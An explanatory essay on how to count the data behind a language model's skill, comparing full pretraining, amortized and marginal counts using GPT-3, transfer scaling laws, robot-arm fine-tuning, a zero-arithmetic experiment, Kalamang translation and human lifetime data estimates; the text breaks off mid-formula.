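# How to count the data behind an AI skill: the whole pretraining corpus, or only the examples added afterwards

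## Two ways to count the data behind a skill

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Its developers train it on hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens. People then use the same model for translation, arithmetic, programming and many other tasks, and for some of these it needs only a few examples, or none.

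Researchers use the term "sample efficiency" to mean how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. The term is ambiguous for a language model because it doesn't specify whether to count the pretraining corpus. People who agree on every fact about a model can therefore disagree about how efficiently it learns a new skill. Someone who counts the whole corpus toward each skill will conclude that the model learns very wastefully, while someone who counts only the few examples added afterwards may conclude that it learns about as fast as a person.

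### What happens at each stage of training

The first and largest stage is pretraining. The training program shows the model a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of the next token with the token that actually follows, and slightly adjusts the model's weights (the numbers inside the network that determine its output) to make the right token more probable. Nobody has to label the text. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, has 175 billion weights and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. According to Gwern Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), that was only about half a pass through the corpus, so the number of tokens the model read differs from the number collected.

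Adaptation is anything that developers or users do after pretraining to give the model a particular skill. The lightest form is prompting. A user who wants anagrams solved can type a dozen scrambled words with their solutions, add a new scrambled word, and let the model continue the text. Learning a task from examples in the prompt is called in-context learning. The weights don't change, so the next user has to supply the examples again.

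Fine-tuning changes the weights, so its effect lasts. The developer resumes training on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as legal contracts paired with summaries. OpenAI's documentation for fine-tuning GPT-3 recommended at least 500 examples for uses such as chatbots, with one or two passes through them. At 200 tokens each, 500 examples would total 100,000 tokens, about fifty times what fit in a GPT-3 prompt but a tiny fraction of the pretraining text.

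In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, a person or a program scores them, and the training algorithm updates the weights to make the successful ones more likely. *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap*, a 2026 essay, describes the common versions for language models as updating from sampled attempts, without a learned model of the environment to practise in.

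Data is harder to count at this stage because the model generates much of its own. Suppose a developer writes 1,000 problems and has the model try each one 300 times. The developer could count 1,000 problems or 300,000 attempts. A commenter on the 2026 essay discussed a similar case, DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing about 40 million games against itself. The commenter argued that even if only 100 of those games had to take place outside the program's own simulation, the 40 million would remain an important fact about how the system learns. That seems right, because leaving out the attempts would make reinforcement learning appear to need little data merely because no human wrote them.

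### The counts in symbols

Let P stand for the tokens a model reads in pretraining, m for the tokens of adaptation that one skill requires (attempts included), and K for the number of skills that draw on the same pretraining. The data behind one skill is then:

- full charge: P + m
- amortized share: P/K + m
- marginal cost: m

When people disagree about how to count the data, they usually have the full charge and the marginal cost in mind. The amortized share lies between the two, and K determines how close it is to each.

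For GPT-3, P is about 3×10^11 tokens. Its prompt could hold 2,048 tokens, so m = 2,000 is close to the most example text a user could give it at once. No one has a count of the model's skills, so K = 10,000 is a round number for illustration. The full count for a skill, P + m, is then 300,000,002,000 tokens. The amortized count, P/K + m, is 30,002,000, and the marginal count, m, is 2,000. For the same model and task, the largest count is about 150 million times the smallest.

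As K grows, P/K shrinks towards zero and the amortized share approaches m:

| Skills sharing the pretraining (K) | Pretraining tokens per skill (P/K) | Amortized share (P/K + m) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300,000,000,000 | 300,000,002,000 |
| 10,000 | 30,000,000 | 30,002,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 300,000 | 302,000 |
| 150,000,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| 10,000,000,000 | 30 | 2,030 |

The average approaches the marginal figure slowly as the number of skills grows. With 10,000 skills, pretraining still makes up more than 99.99% of each skill's share of the data. The two parts become equal only at K = P/m, which is 150 million skills, more than a person could easily list. So saying that a model "spreads its training over thousands of tasks" does not by itself justify quoting the marginal figure as the average. Dividing by the number of copies of the trained model has different consequences.

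K is also the least well defined of the quantities. Adding two-digit numbers and adding three-digit numbers could count as one skill or two. An analyst who divides skills more finely gets a larger K and a smaller share for each skill, even though the model has learned nothing more.

The counts can be checked by adding them up. A developer who taught GPT-3 10,000 skills at 2,000 tokens each would have used P + Km, or about 300.02 billion tokens. The amortized shares (P/K + m each) sum to that total. The full counts (P + m each) sum to about 3 quadrillion because they include the same corpus 10,000 times. The marginal counts (m each) sum to 20 million because they leave out the corpus. The right count still depends on the question. A group that has no model and wants one skill needs P + m tokens, while a group that already has the model needs only m. But when averaging over many skills, the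 counts should add up to the number of tokens someone actually used.

### The few-shot claim

The distinction became pressing with GPT-3. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced the model, Tom Brown, Benjamin Mann, Nick Ryder and colleagues tested it on dozens of tasks without changing its weights. In the zero-shot condition, they gave it only an instruction. In the few-shot condition, they put as many worked examples into the prompt as would fit, typically between 10 and 100, and the "few" in the title refers to this number, m.

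"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" acknowledges that GPT-3 came closer to human sample efficiency at the moment of use but still saw far more text in pretraining than a person sees in a lifetime. The paper names this as a problem for future work.

Their results also show how much the small count can leave unexplained. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with no examples and 71.2% with a prompt full of them. Most of the ability was there before GPT-3 saw any examples, so it would be odd to credit the examples with teaching it. Brown and colleagues acknowledged that they could not tell whether the model learned some tasks from scratch in the prompt or recognised tasks it had already met in training. On another test, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 scored 49.4% with examples, no better than chance. For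 that skill, 2,000 tokens were not enough, and the true m for GPT-3 was unknown.

Branwen drew a stronger conclusion from the paper than the paper itself did. He held that GPT-3 had "learned to learn" because its corpus contained so many different small problems that predicting it well required general methods for picking up a pattern from the preceding text. Its predecessor GPT-2, with 1.5 billion weights, had apparently been too small for this or had not trained for long enough. If Branwen is right, P accounts for the low m as well as for a stock of skills.

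### Total and marginal thinking

The vocabulary of totals and margins comes from an exchange on LessWrong, an online forum. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI development, opened it by asking whether a fact had to occur ten times or ten thousand times in the training text before the model knew it. People commonly said that deep learning needed enormous amounts of data, but published results suggested that larger networks needed to see each item fewer times. He had also heard that GPT-3 knew the names of most prominent members of the rationalist community, the circle of people around the forum. Ten thousand occurrences would mean one mention of each such person in every 30 million tokens, which he found hard to believe given all the other names the model knew.

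The answer that separated "total and marginal thinking" came from the user RyanCarey and appears on the forum under *All of RyanCarey's Comments + Replies*. It is undated there, but he probably wrote it in autumn 2021, since it sits just below his remarks on a discussion that GreaterWrong (2021), a mirror of the forum, dates to 13 October 2021. He argued that GPT-3 is a poor learner in total, because it has to read more than 1,000 times as much text as a human can in a lifetime. Similarly, he said, AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, had to play more than 100 times as many games as a person could. On the margin, he thought GPT-3 was very efficient, able to take up a new text-related task "as easily as a human can". He compared it to an engine that was expensive to build but that its owners could then train to do additional things at little extra cost.

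The first half of this holds up well. RyanCarey asserted the second half without offering a measurement, and the coin-toss result in the GPT-3 paper had already contradicted it as a general rule. His contribution was to separate the two counts. A model can need a lot of data in total and still need few added examples to learn a skill, so evidence for one is not evidence against the other.

Kokotajlo replied that the answer helped him see what people meant, but that they were wrong. On the marginal count, he agreed that both GPT-3 and a person can remember a new fact after reading it once or twice. He objected to the total count because it compared the model's reading with a person's reading and ignored everything else a person takes in, above all through the eyes. With that included, he wrote, it was "not even clear that humans are more sample-efficient than GPT-3". He thought people probably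 still had a mild advantage, which might come from the brain being much larger. He added that he did not trust the argument enough to rely on it.

RyanCarey replied that Kokotajlo had widened only one side of the comparison. If what a person sees and hears counts as data, then walking around and handling objects must count as performance, and GPT-3 can do neither. He argued that text data should be compared with performance on text tasks, or varied experience with performance on varied tasks, and he believed people came out far ahead either way. Kokotajlo answered that nobody had trained a brain-sized network on the amount and variety of data a person gets, so nobody knew how it would perform.

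The dispute over people and models needs its own figures, but the rejoinder's rule that P and K must have the same scope applies to any of the counts. An analyst who divides a text corpus among 10,000 skills should include only skills that the corpus could plausibly have helped with. Including skills such as riding a bicycle produces a smaller but meaningless share.

Kokotajlo's original question was also about facts, and a fact is less to learn than a skill. Someone who doubts that models learn efficiently could accept that GPT-3 remembers a name after a few mentions, but attribute this to predicting text, the one skill it practised throughout pretraining. That would leave open whether m is also small for an unfamiliar skill.

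### Chollet's reason for keeping pretraining in the count

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, had given a reason for counting P before GPT-3 existed. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because an experimenter with unlimited prior knowledge or training data can "buy" as much skill as he likes for a system. For example, a table that lists every sum of two three-digit numbers scores perfectly on three-digit addition but contains nothing that would help with four digits.

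Chollet therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, taking into account its prior knowledge, its experience, and how far the tasks differ from that experience. In his formula, the difficulty of generalising is in the numerator, and prior knowledge and experience are both in the denominator. Moving data from adaptation into pretraining does not raise a system's score, because the information stays in the denominator, so m alone cannot serve as a measure of intelligence.

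Chollet's measure is not quite the same as counting the whole corpus either. He counts only the information relevant to the task, whereas P counts every token, and most of GPT-3's training text has no bearing on anagrams. The full count is at best a crude upper limit on the quantity he had in mind, and nobody knows how to extract the relevant part from 300 billion tokens.

Branwen's account of GPT-3 suggests a partial reply. He estimated that a network can memorise tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general procedure for addition would take up, and it may do so early in training. But a corpus drawn from the internet contains more arithmetic than the network can store, and past some point the most compact way to predict all those sums is to add. On this view, when P is large and varied enough, the network starts to learn general procedures, including procedures for learning, instead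 of memorising more answers. Branwen presented this as a suggestion about a heavily debated matter, and benchmark scores alone cannot confirm a hypothesis about what happens inside the network.

The 2026 essay, evidently by Samuel Knoche, explains the general principle in terms of priors, the expectations a learner starts with. A learner with good priors needs few observations, while one with none needs a great many even for a simple task. Knoche therefore describes the thirty hours people spend learning to drive as fine-tuning after two decades of pretraining. He and Chollet agree that much of a person's or machine's skill depends on prior learning. Chollet concludes that a measure of intelligence must account for that learning, while Knoche concludes that many of the comparisons that make machines look hopeless count it for the machine but not for the person.

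Both counts are ways to judge how good a learner the system is, but a forecaster may need to know which one bears on when dangerous competence will appear. Dangerous competence is skill at a task that could cause severe harm, such as attacking computer networks or acting for long periods outside human control. Skill gained from large amounts of training data does as much damage as any other kind, so a model that can break into a hospital's network is dangerous however Chollet's formula would rate its training. If each such skill required data on the scale of P, developers and regulators could expect to see it coming. But if a pretrained model needs only a small m, the time between having the model and having the skill could be very short.

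## Measuring how much data a pretrained model still needs

A developer can find m, the amount of adaptation data a skill requires, by adding data until the model reaches the level she wants. But she can't tell from m how much pretraining contributed. If a model learns to predict Python code well from 300,000 characters of it, the model may have learned most of what it needed in pretraining, or Python may just be easy to predict. To find out which, she needs a second model that has had no pretraining.

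### The comparison step by step

The researcher takes two networks of the same design and size, one with random weights and one pretrained. She chooses a skill, a test of it that neither network has trained on, and a target score. She trains fresh copies of both networks on increasing amounts of task data, such as 100, 1,000 and 10,000 examples, and scores each copy on the test. She then finds the smallest amount of data each network needs to reach the target. If a network reaches it somewhere between two amounts she tried, she estimates that amount from the results on either side.

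Suppose the network without pretraining needs S tokens of task data and the pretrained one needs m. The comparison gives:

- effective data transferred: S − m, the task data that pretraining replaced
- multiplier: S/m, how far pretraining stretched each token of task data
- acquisition cost: m/S, the share of the from-scratch data that the pretrained model still needs

If S is 1,000,000 and m is 10,000, pretraining replaced 990,000 tokens, the multiplier is 100, and the acquisition cost is 1%. None of these calculations uses P, the size of the pretraining corpus, so they measure how much a skill gained from pretraining but not how much data the pretraining used.

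S is often the harder number to get. For many skills, nobody has enough task data to train a good model from scratch, so researchers have to extrapolate. Prompting also has no direct equivalent for a model trained from scratch. A network with random weights can't learn from a prompt, so the comparison model has to train on the examples instead.

### From English to Python

The measure comes from *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021). The researchers trained transformers, the kind of network behind GPT-3, in sizes spanning four orders of magnitude. Some networks learned Python from scratch, some trained first on 24 billion characters of ordinary text, and others trained first on an equal mixture of text and code in other programming languages. The researchers compared the networks by loss, the average error in predicting the next token of unseen Python, which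 doesn't directly measure whether a network can write working programs.

They found that one formula fitted the results well as long as Python was scarce:

D_T = k · D_F^α · N^β

D_F is the number of characters of Python used for fine-tuning. D_T, the effective data transferred, is the extra Python that a model of the same size trained from scratch would have needed to reach the same loss. N is the number of weights, excluding those that only encode the vocabulary and word positions. For transfer from English text to Python, k = 1.9×10^4, α = 0.18 and β = 0.38.

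For a model with 40 million weights and 3×10^5 characters of Python, D_F^0.18 is about 9.7 and N^0.38 is about 774, so D_T is about 19,000 × 9.7 × 774, or 1.4×10^8 characters. That is about 475 times D_F, which makes D_F roughly 0.2% of D_T. Hernandez and colleagues read the same case off their graph and put the ratio at about 1,000. The formula is a single fit to many runs, so it need not pass through every point, but the discrepancy is a reason not to quote such a multiplier to two or three digits.

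Pretraining on text saved 142 million characters of Python, but the text corpus contained 24 billion characters, about 170 for each character saved. A developer who wanted only Python, and could get enough of it, would have done better to skip the English, though that changes once enough other skills share the same text. Hernandez and colleagues mostly leave pretraining out of their efficiency comparisons, arguing that this makes sense for someone who already has a pretrained model. The same reasoning supports the marginal count.

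The exponents imply that a larger model also needs less task data. Making the model ten times larger multiplies the transfer by 2.4, while using ten times more Python multiplies it by only 1.5. Multiplying the model's size by ten therefore increases the transfer about as much as multiplying its fine-tuning data by a hundred. The exponent for model size, β, was the same whether the pretraining corpus was plain text or half code, and the researchers suspect that it depends only on the type of network and the target skill.

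Putting other programming languages into half of the corpus helped less than the researchers had expected, so code in C or Java is apparently a poor substitute for Python. With k = 2.1×10^5 and α = 0.096, the 40-million-weight model's D_T rises to about 5.5×10^8 characters, just under four times the figure for plain text.

Hernandez and colleagues also extended the formula to a model of GPT-3's size. Using a single character of Python to stand in for no examples, they estimated that pretraining on text alone would be worth 370 million characters of Python. Adding 300 characters of examples would multiply that figure by 2.8. This agrees with GPT-3's results on TriviaQA, where the model had most of its ability without any examples in the prompt. The researchers themselves call the extrapolation speculative. It extends the formula to a model a hundred times larger and a dataset a hundred thousand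 times smaller, and it treats text in a prompt as if it were fine-tuning data.

A simpler worry was that the "English" corpus might contain some Python. Before any fine-tuning, the larger models predicted Python about as well as if they had trained from scratch on an amount of Python equal to 0.3% of the text. The researchers therefore added that much real Python to the corpus. If the original result had come from an equal amount of hidden Python, the effective amount should have doubled. It grew to 4.5 times its original size, so each added character was worth about three and a half in that mixture. On those figures, any hidden Python would have made up less than 0.1% of the corpus, and most of the effect would still have come from the English.

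### Why the advantage shrinks, and can reverse

Since α is well below 1, D_T grows much more slowly than D_F. For the 40-million-weight model, the formula gives a multiplier of 475 with 300,000 characters of Python, 72 with 3 million and 11 with 30 million. Over that range, D_F grows a hundredfold while D_T only somewhat more than doubles. A multiplier therefore means little without the amount of task data used to measure it.

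A likely reason is that English and Python overlap only in part. Python code contains English words in its comments and names, and keeping track of something mentioned forty lines earlier is useful in both. Pretraining on English can teach these shared parts in advance. The model has to learn the rest of Python from Python code, however much English it was trained on, and as the fine-tuning set grows, it begins to cover the shared parts as well. Hernandez and colleagues similarly describe pretraining as covering part of the task, but less densely than task data would.

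Pretraining can hurt performance when task data is plentiful. The smallest models in the study, with about a million weights, did better when trained from scratch than when pretrained once they had more than about 100 million characters of Python. The researchers estimated how much Python a model of a given size needs to get within 1% of its best possible performance, and small pretrained models still fell short of the from-scratch result with 10 or even 100 times that amount. They called this ossification, meaning that the weights have set in a form that suits the pretraining text and fine-tuning can't fully reshape them. S is then smaller than m, so the effective data transferred is negative.

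It is unclear how general ossification is. Hernandez and colleagues took their training settings from work on models trained from scratch, and they said that better tuning might remove the pretrained models' disadvantage or that large models might behave differently. They also studied only one target language and one kind of training. For most skills people care about, task data is scarce enough that the question doesn't come up.

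### Does more pretraining lower the need for task data?

The formula for D_T contains the size of the model and the amount of task data, but nothing for the amount of pretraining. It can't tell a developer whether doubling P would make m any smaller. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, took this up with a model of 2.8 billion weights whose makers had saved copies at many points during pretraining. He fine-tuned 15 of these copies on small samples from five datasets, 750 runs in all, and fitted a formula that earlier researchers had used for images:

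L = (A/p^a + G)/f^b + E

Here L is the loss on the new dataset, p is the number of pretraining steps and f is the amount of fine-tuning data. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited fine-tuning data. As p grows, A/p^a shrinks towards zero, leaving only G in the bracket. Barnett calls G the transfer gap, the part of the problem that no amount of pretraining on the original corpus would remove.

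The last saved copy was trained for 143,000 steps, or about 300 billion tokens. Putting that number and the fitted values into the formula gives a rough estimate of how far more data of either kind could still reduce the loss. The percentages are reductions in the part of the loss above E.

| Fine-tuning dataset | Transfer gap (G) | Unlimited further pretraining | Doubling the fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|---|
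| Invented encyclopedia | 2.57 | 2% | 8% |
| Statistics textbook | 1.31 | 7% | 8% |
| Enron company emails | 0.60 | 18% | 10% |
| Cat genome | 0.55 | 2% | 15% |
| Recent mathematics papers | 0.17 | 20% | 4% |

For the encyclopedia, which consists of biographies from a made-up universe, doubling the fine-tuning data would help more than any amount of extra pretraining. For the mathematics papers, extra pretraining would help more than doubling the fine-tuning data. So a developer can't assume that a larger P will keep reducing m. The effect depends on how much the corpus has in common with the skill, and for some skills this model had already gained nearly all it could from the corpus.

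A small gap doesn't always mean a skill is close to the corpus. The cat genome has one of the smaller gaps in the table even though DNA is nothing like English. Barnett attributes this to its high E, which means that no model can predict most of the sequence, so there is little to learn and little that pretraining could fail to teach. His estimates also come from one model size and very small fine-tuning sets, and the range for the mathematics papers extends down to zero. He suspected that larger models have smaller gaps but didn't test it, and he warned against applying the numbers to models in very different settings.

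### Robot arms

Loss on text is easy to measure but unlike most things a person would call a skill. Robotics is a more tangible test, and its task data takes a lot of work to collect because someone has to steer the robot through each example by hand. Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, used an arm that costs a few hundred dollars in parts. The arm had 30 seconds to put a green ball in a basket while ignoring two red ones.

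He trained four kinds of control model on 12, 25, 50, 100 and 200 demonstrations. The most instructive comparison is between ACT, which had no earlier robot training, and π0.5, a 4.1-billion-weight model that its developers had pretrained on data from many robots. Each figure is the number of successes in 40 attempts.

| Demonstrations | ACT | π0.5 after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 16 |
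| 25 | 11 | 28 |
| 50 | 18 | 27 |
| 100 | 37 | 30 |
| 200 | 35 | 29 |

At a chosen level of 28 successes, π0.5 needed 25 demonstrations. ACT passed that level between 50 and 100 demonstrations, or at about 72 by logarithmic interpolation, so π0.5 needed about a third as many. At a chosen level of 35, ACT needed 100 demonstrations and π0.5 never reached it, so there is no m to report. Pretraining helped a great deal when demonstrations were few, but it didn't raise the highest number of successes in this experiment.

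The experiment can't establish that this is ossification, although it looks like it, because every π0.5 model trained for the same number of steps whatever the amount of data. The model given 12 demonstrations went through each one about 31 times, while the model given 200 went through each only about twice and may have needed longer training. Cowling explicitly says he doesn't claim that more data had stopped helping. The comparison also departs from the ideal procedure in that the models differ in size and design, and ACT's image-processing part had been pretrained on photographs, so even the "from scratch" column includes some earlier learning. Forty attempts is also a small sample, and when he tested the same trained model twice, the results differed by two successes in ten on average.

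The method of fine-tuning mattered more than most changes in the amount of data. In the results above, Cowling had updated about a tenth of π0.5's weights. He had first tried low-rank adaptation, which uses fewer computing resources by freezing the original weights and training a small set of added ones, here equal to 0.07% of the model. Those versions succeeded in 4 of 110 attempts, compared with 130 of 200 for the later method. Someone who had tried only low-rank adaptation would have concluded that 200 demonstrations weren't enough, although 25 were enough with the later method. Any measured m is therefore an upper limit, because a better fine-tuning method may need less data.

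*HOST* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a much smaller m. It describes a two-armed robot that attempts a new task after seeing one video of a person doing it, without any change to its weights. On tasks that the researchers say required skills absent from its training data, it succeeded 62% of the time on average. The best competing model reached 56% after fine-tuning on 50 demonstrations per task.

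The marginal count is one video, but the system had already trained on 193,462 recordings of robots at work and 5,847 videos of people, so the full count for a single new skill is 199,310 recordings. When Chen and colleagues left out the robot-only stage of training, the system did poorly, and its success on new tasks rose steadily as they put more of that data back. A rival method given the same video and the same training stages scored 43 points lower. The low marginal count therefore depended both on a large amount of earlier data and on a design that taught the system to follow a demonstration.

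The claim that HOST needs 50 times fewer demonstrations deserves some caution. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the competing models with low-rank adaptation, the method that failed badly for Cowling. Their robots and settings differed from Cowling's, and their fine-tuned models clearly learned something, but a stronger fine-tuning method might have matched 62% with fewer than 50 demonstrations. The claim also compares two different units of data, a video of a person and a remotely steered demonstration.

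### Did the examples teach the skill?

Brown and colleagues couldn't tell whether GPT-3 had learned some tasks from its prompt or only recognised them, and the same doubt applies to any small m. Comparing the score with and without examples helps but doesn't settle the matter, since a model may fail without examples only because it misunderstood the request. Testing a skill that the pretraining corpus didn't contain is a firmer check.

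Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026), in *Nothing from Something*, did this with the number zero. They turned most numbers in a collection of web text into words, to keep more of the text, then removed every document that still contained digits or mathematical symbols. This left about 45% of the documents. They pretrained a model with GPT-2's design and 124 million weights on this text for about 48 billion tokens, then trained it on 10,000 sums such as 4+9−8+8=13. None of the sums added or subtracted zero or had zero as the answer, though the digit did appear at the end of answers such as 10.

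The model learned the sums but failed on those with zero. So did every other model the researchers tried, including one pretrained on unfiltered text and two publicly available models with a billion weights. Adding 64 sums with zero to the training set brought accuracy above 60%, and adding 1,024 brought it above 90%. The examples clearly taught something, because the models failed on such sums without them.

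Pretraining still helped. Zeng and colleagues ran the same experiment on a network with no pretraining and found that the pretrained one needed 48.5% fewer examples with zero to reach the same accuracy. That is a multiplier of about two, far below the 475 for Python. English text has much more in common with Python than this filtered text had with arithmetic.

How much data the model needed to learn to add zero depends on what is counted. The 64 examples were part of a set of 10,000, and the model could hardly have learned to add zero without learning to add. It was also trained on each example about 160 times, so the 64 examples were presented about 10,000 times in total.

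The filter removed the notation for zero more thoroughly than the idea. Number words, dates and times stayed in the text, and the word "nothing" must have appeared very often. Zeng and colleagues leave open whether the model drew on such words. They also found that zero was unusually hard. When they instead withheld a digit from the middle of the range, such as 4 or 5, the model did far better without any examples, perhaps because it could place the missing digit between its neighbours. A model can still have a skill that was left out of its training data, which is a problem for developers who withhold dangerous skills on purpose.

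Another way to find an unfamiliar skill is to pick one that barely appears on the internet. In 2023 Tanzer and colleagues introduced Machine Translation from One Book, a test in which a model translates between English and Kalamang, a language with almost no presence on the web. The model learns Kalamang from materials in the prompt. According to *Cartridges* (2025), a paper on handling long prompts more efficiently, these are a grammar book, a word list and 375 sentences with translations.

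*Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (2025) gives the original score for translating into Kalamang as 45.8 on ChrF, a scale that measures how many short runs of characters a translation shares with the correct one. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could take in the whole grammar book at once, later scored 59.1, more than a person who had learned from the same materials. It seemed that a model could read a grammar and apply it.

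In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) tested which part of the book was responsible. They gave a smaller Gemini model the book's translated example sentences and word pairs separately from its grammar explanations. They scored the translations with ChrF++, which also takes word order into account, so these scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones.

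| Material in the prompt | Tokens | Score into Kalamang | Score into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Translated examples only | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |

The low scores in the first row confirm that the model knew very little Kalamang beforehand, so it did learn something from the book. Nearly all of the gain came from the translated examples, which make up less than a fifth of the text. Translating into English, the model scored as well with the examples alone as with the whole book. Translating into Kalamang, it scored 3.6 points higher with the whole book than with the examples, and the explanations alone were better than nothing. Aycock and colleagues attribute these differences to the words in the prompt rather than to the grammar. Across all their prompts, the score rose with the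 share of the test's words that appeared in the prompt, and the explanations added nothing significant beyond the words they contained.

They allow that language models may be able to make some use of grammar. A short list of the language's features, such as its word order, combined with the translated examples, gave the best results when the task was to tell a correct sentence from a scrambled one. For translation, though, the model took mostly vocabulary from the book, and its skill at translating came from pretraining. *Speaking of Language* (2026), a survey of research on using descriptions of language, still treats it as doubtful that current models understand a reference grammar.

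The finding also lowers m from the book's full 99,600 tokens to the 18,300 that did about as well. Aycock and colleagues got an even better score translating into Kalamang, 38.9, by searching the book's examples for the five closest matches to each word in the sentence and putting only those in the prompt, about 800 tokens on average. But m should still include all 15,600 tokens of examples, because each sentence needs different ones and somebody had to collect them all before the program could search them.

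## Comparing a model with a person on equal terms

The measurements so far compare one model with another. A person is harder to measure because nobody has recorded what she learned in the years before she took up a new skill. As with a model, P is everything she took in before she began the skill, and m is the practice she then needs.

A fair comparison uses P + m for both learners or m for both. Mixing the two counts can greatly distort the result. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026) estimates that a teenager needs about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive. Sixteen years of growing up come to roughly 90,000 waking hours, so including them raises the human figure about 4,500-fold. Patel includes those years and still estimates that Waymo and Tesla needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data for their self-driving systems.

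The rule also applies to the amortized share. An analyst who divides a model's corpus among its skills should also divide a person's upbringing among the person's skills.

### Words over a lifetime

Language is the part of a person's P that researchers can estimate best. Patel assumes a person takes in about 2,000 words an hour, which adds up to about 200 million tokens by adulthood. He estimates that leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times the human figure, and 200 trillion is a million times that figure.

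People differ a great deal in how much language they meet. Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, worked out rough upper and lower limits from recordings of children's homes:

| Language environment | Words by age 5 | Words by age 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Very little speech | 6 million | 30 million |
| A great deal of speech | 60 million | 200 million |
| A great deal of speech, plus two or three books a week | – | 400 million |

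GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, which is 750 times the heavy reader's total and 50,000 times that of the five-year-old who heard the least. Frank, who also included a later and larger training run, estimated the gap at 1,000 to 100,000 times. Training corpora have grown since then, to between about 15 and 40 trillion tokens for the recent open models Knoche lists.

A measure of sample efficiency should hold the level of skill fixed, but these ratios compare only amounts of data. A model that has read 40 trillion tokens can answer questions about law, medicine and chemistry in dozens of languages, which nobody can do after 200 million words. But Frank points out that even a child who hears little language can learn the rules of a new board game at school. He wrote that models trained on as few words as a child hears could at best produce incoherent text and couldn't learn from a prompt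 at all.

That second comparison gives the model and the person the same amount of data and compares their skill. The BabyLM challenge, a contest to train the best model on 10 million or 100 million words, is based on the same idea. Frank warns that this comparison also has a weakness, since tests for children are usually simpler than tests for models and come with more help. The size of the gap therefore depends on the skill, but a gap of a factor of thousands would still be large even if the estimate were well off.

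### What the senses add

Kokotajlo had objected that a count of words leaves out everything a person sees, and Knoche estimates how much that is. Each eye sends signals to the brain along about a million nerve fibres. Knoche assumes each fibre carries 10 bits per second, a rate based on recordings from guinea-pig retinas. He multiplies by 1.2 instead of 2 to include the second eye, because both eyes see nearly the same scene. By age twelve, after 200 million waking seconds, a child has received about 2.4×10^15 bits. A corpus of 40 trillion tokens, at about 4 bits of information per token, contains 1.6×10^14 bits. By this estimate, the child has taken in 15 times as much data as the model.

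Patel also considers the senses but estimates only tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. At 4 bits per token, Knoche's total would be 600 trillion tokens, at least several hundred times as many. The main difficulty is that much of what the senses take in is redundant. A child looking at a wall for a minute receives hundreds of millions of bits and learns almost nothing from most of them. Knoche acknowledges that he hasn't removed this kind of repetition, and there is no agreed way to convert the eye's signals into an equivalent amount of text.

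Patel replies, without relying on the conversion, that blind and deaf people lack much of this data yet have the same general intelligence as everyone else. Deaf people who communicate only by signing and reading also take in far fewer than 200 million words. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who compares brains with AI systems, made a similar point in the discussion under Knoche's essay. He recalled, without having checked, that more than 99% of the data reaching the brain is visual. If so, a person born blind grows up with less than 1% of the usual data and is just as capable, except where sight matters.

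The strength of this point depends on that percentage. Knoche thinks hearing, touch, balance and the sense of limb position might double the visual total. If so, a blind child would lose only about half of her data and would still have taken in many times as much as a model. Deafblind people are a better test because they also lack hearing, though they keep touch and movement.

The cases make it hard to believe that the quantity of sensory data explains human learning. They are still consistent with a weaker claim, that a learner needs some direct experience of objects and space and that a fairly small amount from any of several senses is enough. Frank lists this kind of grounding among his possible explanations because it connects words to things in the world. A text-only model has to work out those connections from other words.

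Byrnes also applied the rule to models. Anyone who adds a person's vision to her P should also count the pictures and video in a frontier model's training data, which he guessed would amount to a lot of data.

### Evolution as pretraining

A newborn is the product of hundreds of millions of years of selection, so perhaps her P should include that history. Some psychologists think that infants are born with basic knowledge of objects, agents and events, which would give them a big head start over a network with random weights.

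Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold a trained model. It has about 3 billion base pairs, each of which takes 2 bits to record because there are four kinds. That makes 0.75 gigabytes, not the 3 gigabytes he gives. A model with 5 trillion weights, Patel's estimate for the current frontier, takes up 5,000 gigabytes at one byte per weight. Only part of the genome relates to the brain, so evolution can't have supplied anything like a full set of trained connections. Patel thinks evolution supplied something closer to the settings of the learning process and the goals that drive it, while the connections form during a person's life.

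The argument limits how much information evolution could store, but not how much data that information saves a learner. A short rule can replace a long table, as in Chollet's example of addition. Knoche suggests that inborn drives such as curiosity could work this way. They may take little space to store, and they steer a child towards experiences she can learn from. Finding them still took an enormous search, in which each animal's life was one trial.

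Nobody can express that search in tokens, and counting it on one side only would break the rule again. The design of a language model also came out of a long search, in which researchers ran many experiments and discarded most of the results, and no one adds those experiments to P. The simplest equal treatment is to leave out both searches and count what each learner took in afterwards. Counted this way, evolution helps explain why a person needs less data, but it doesn't reduce the gap. Patel adds that evolution wouldn't explain why models still need so much expert data after pretraining.

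### The brain's greater size

Larger models need less data to reach a given loss, and the brain is 15 to 20 times larger than a frontier model if a synapse, the connection between two nerve cells, does about the same work as a weight. Patel and Knoche both treat that equivalence as a rough assumption. Patel compares 100 trillion synapses with 5 trillion weights in a frontier model, while Knoche compares 150 trillion with a rumoured 10 trillion for Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

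A formula from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, gives an estimate. They trained over 400 language models and fitted the final loss as

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

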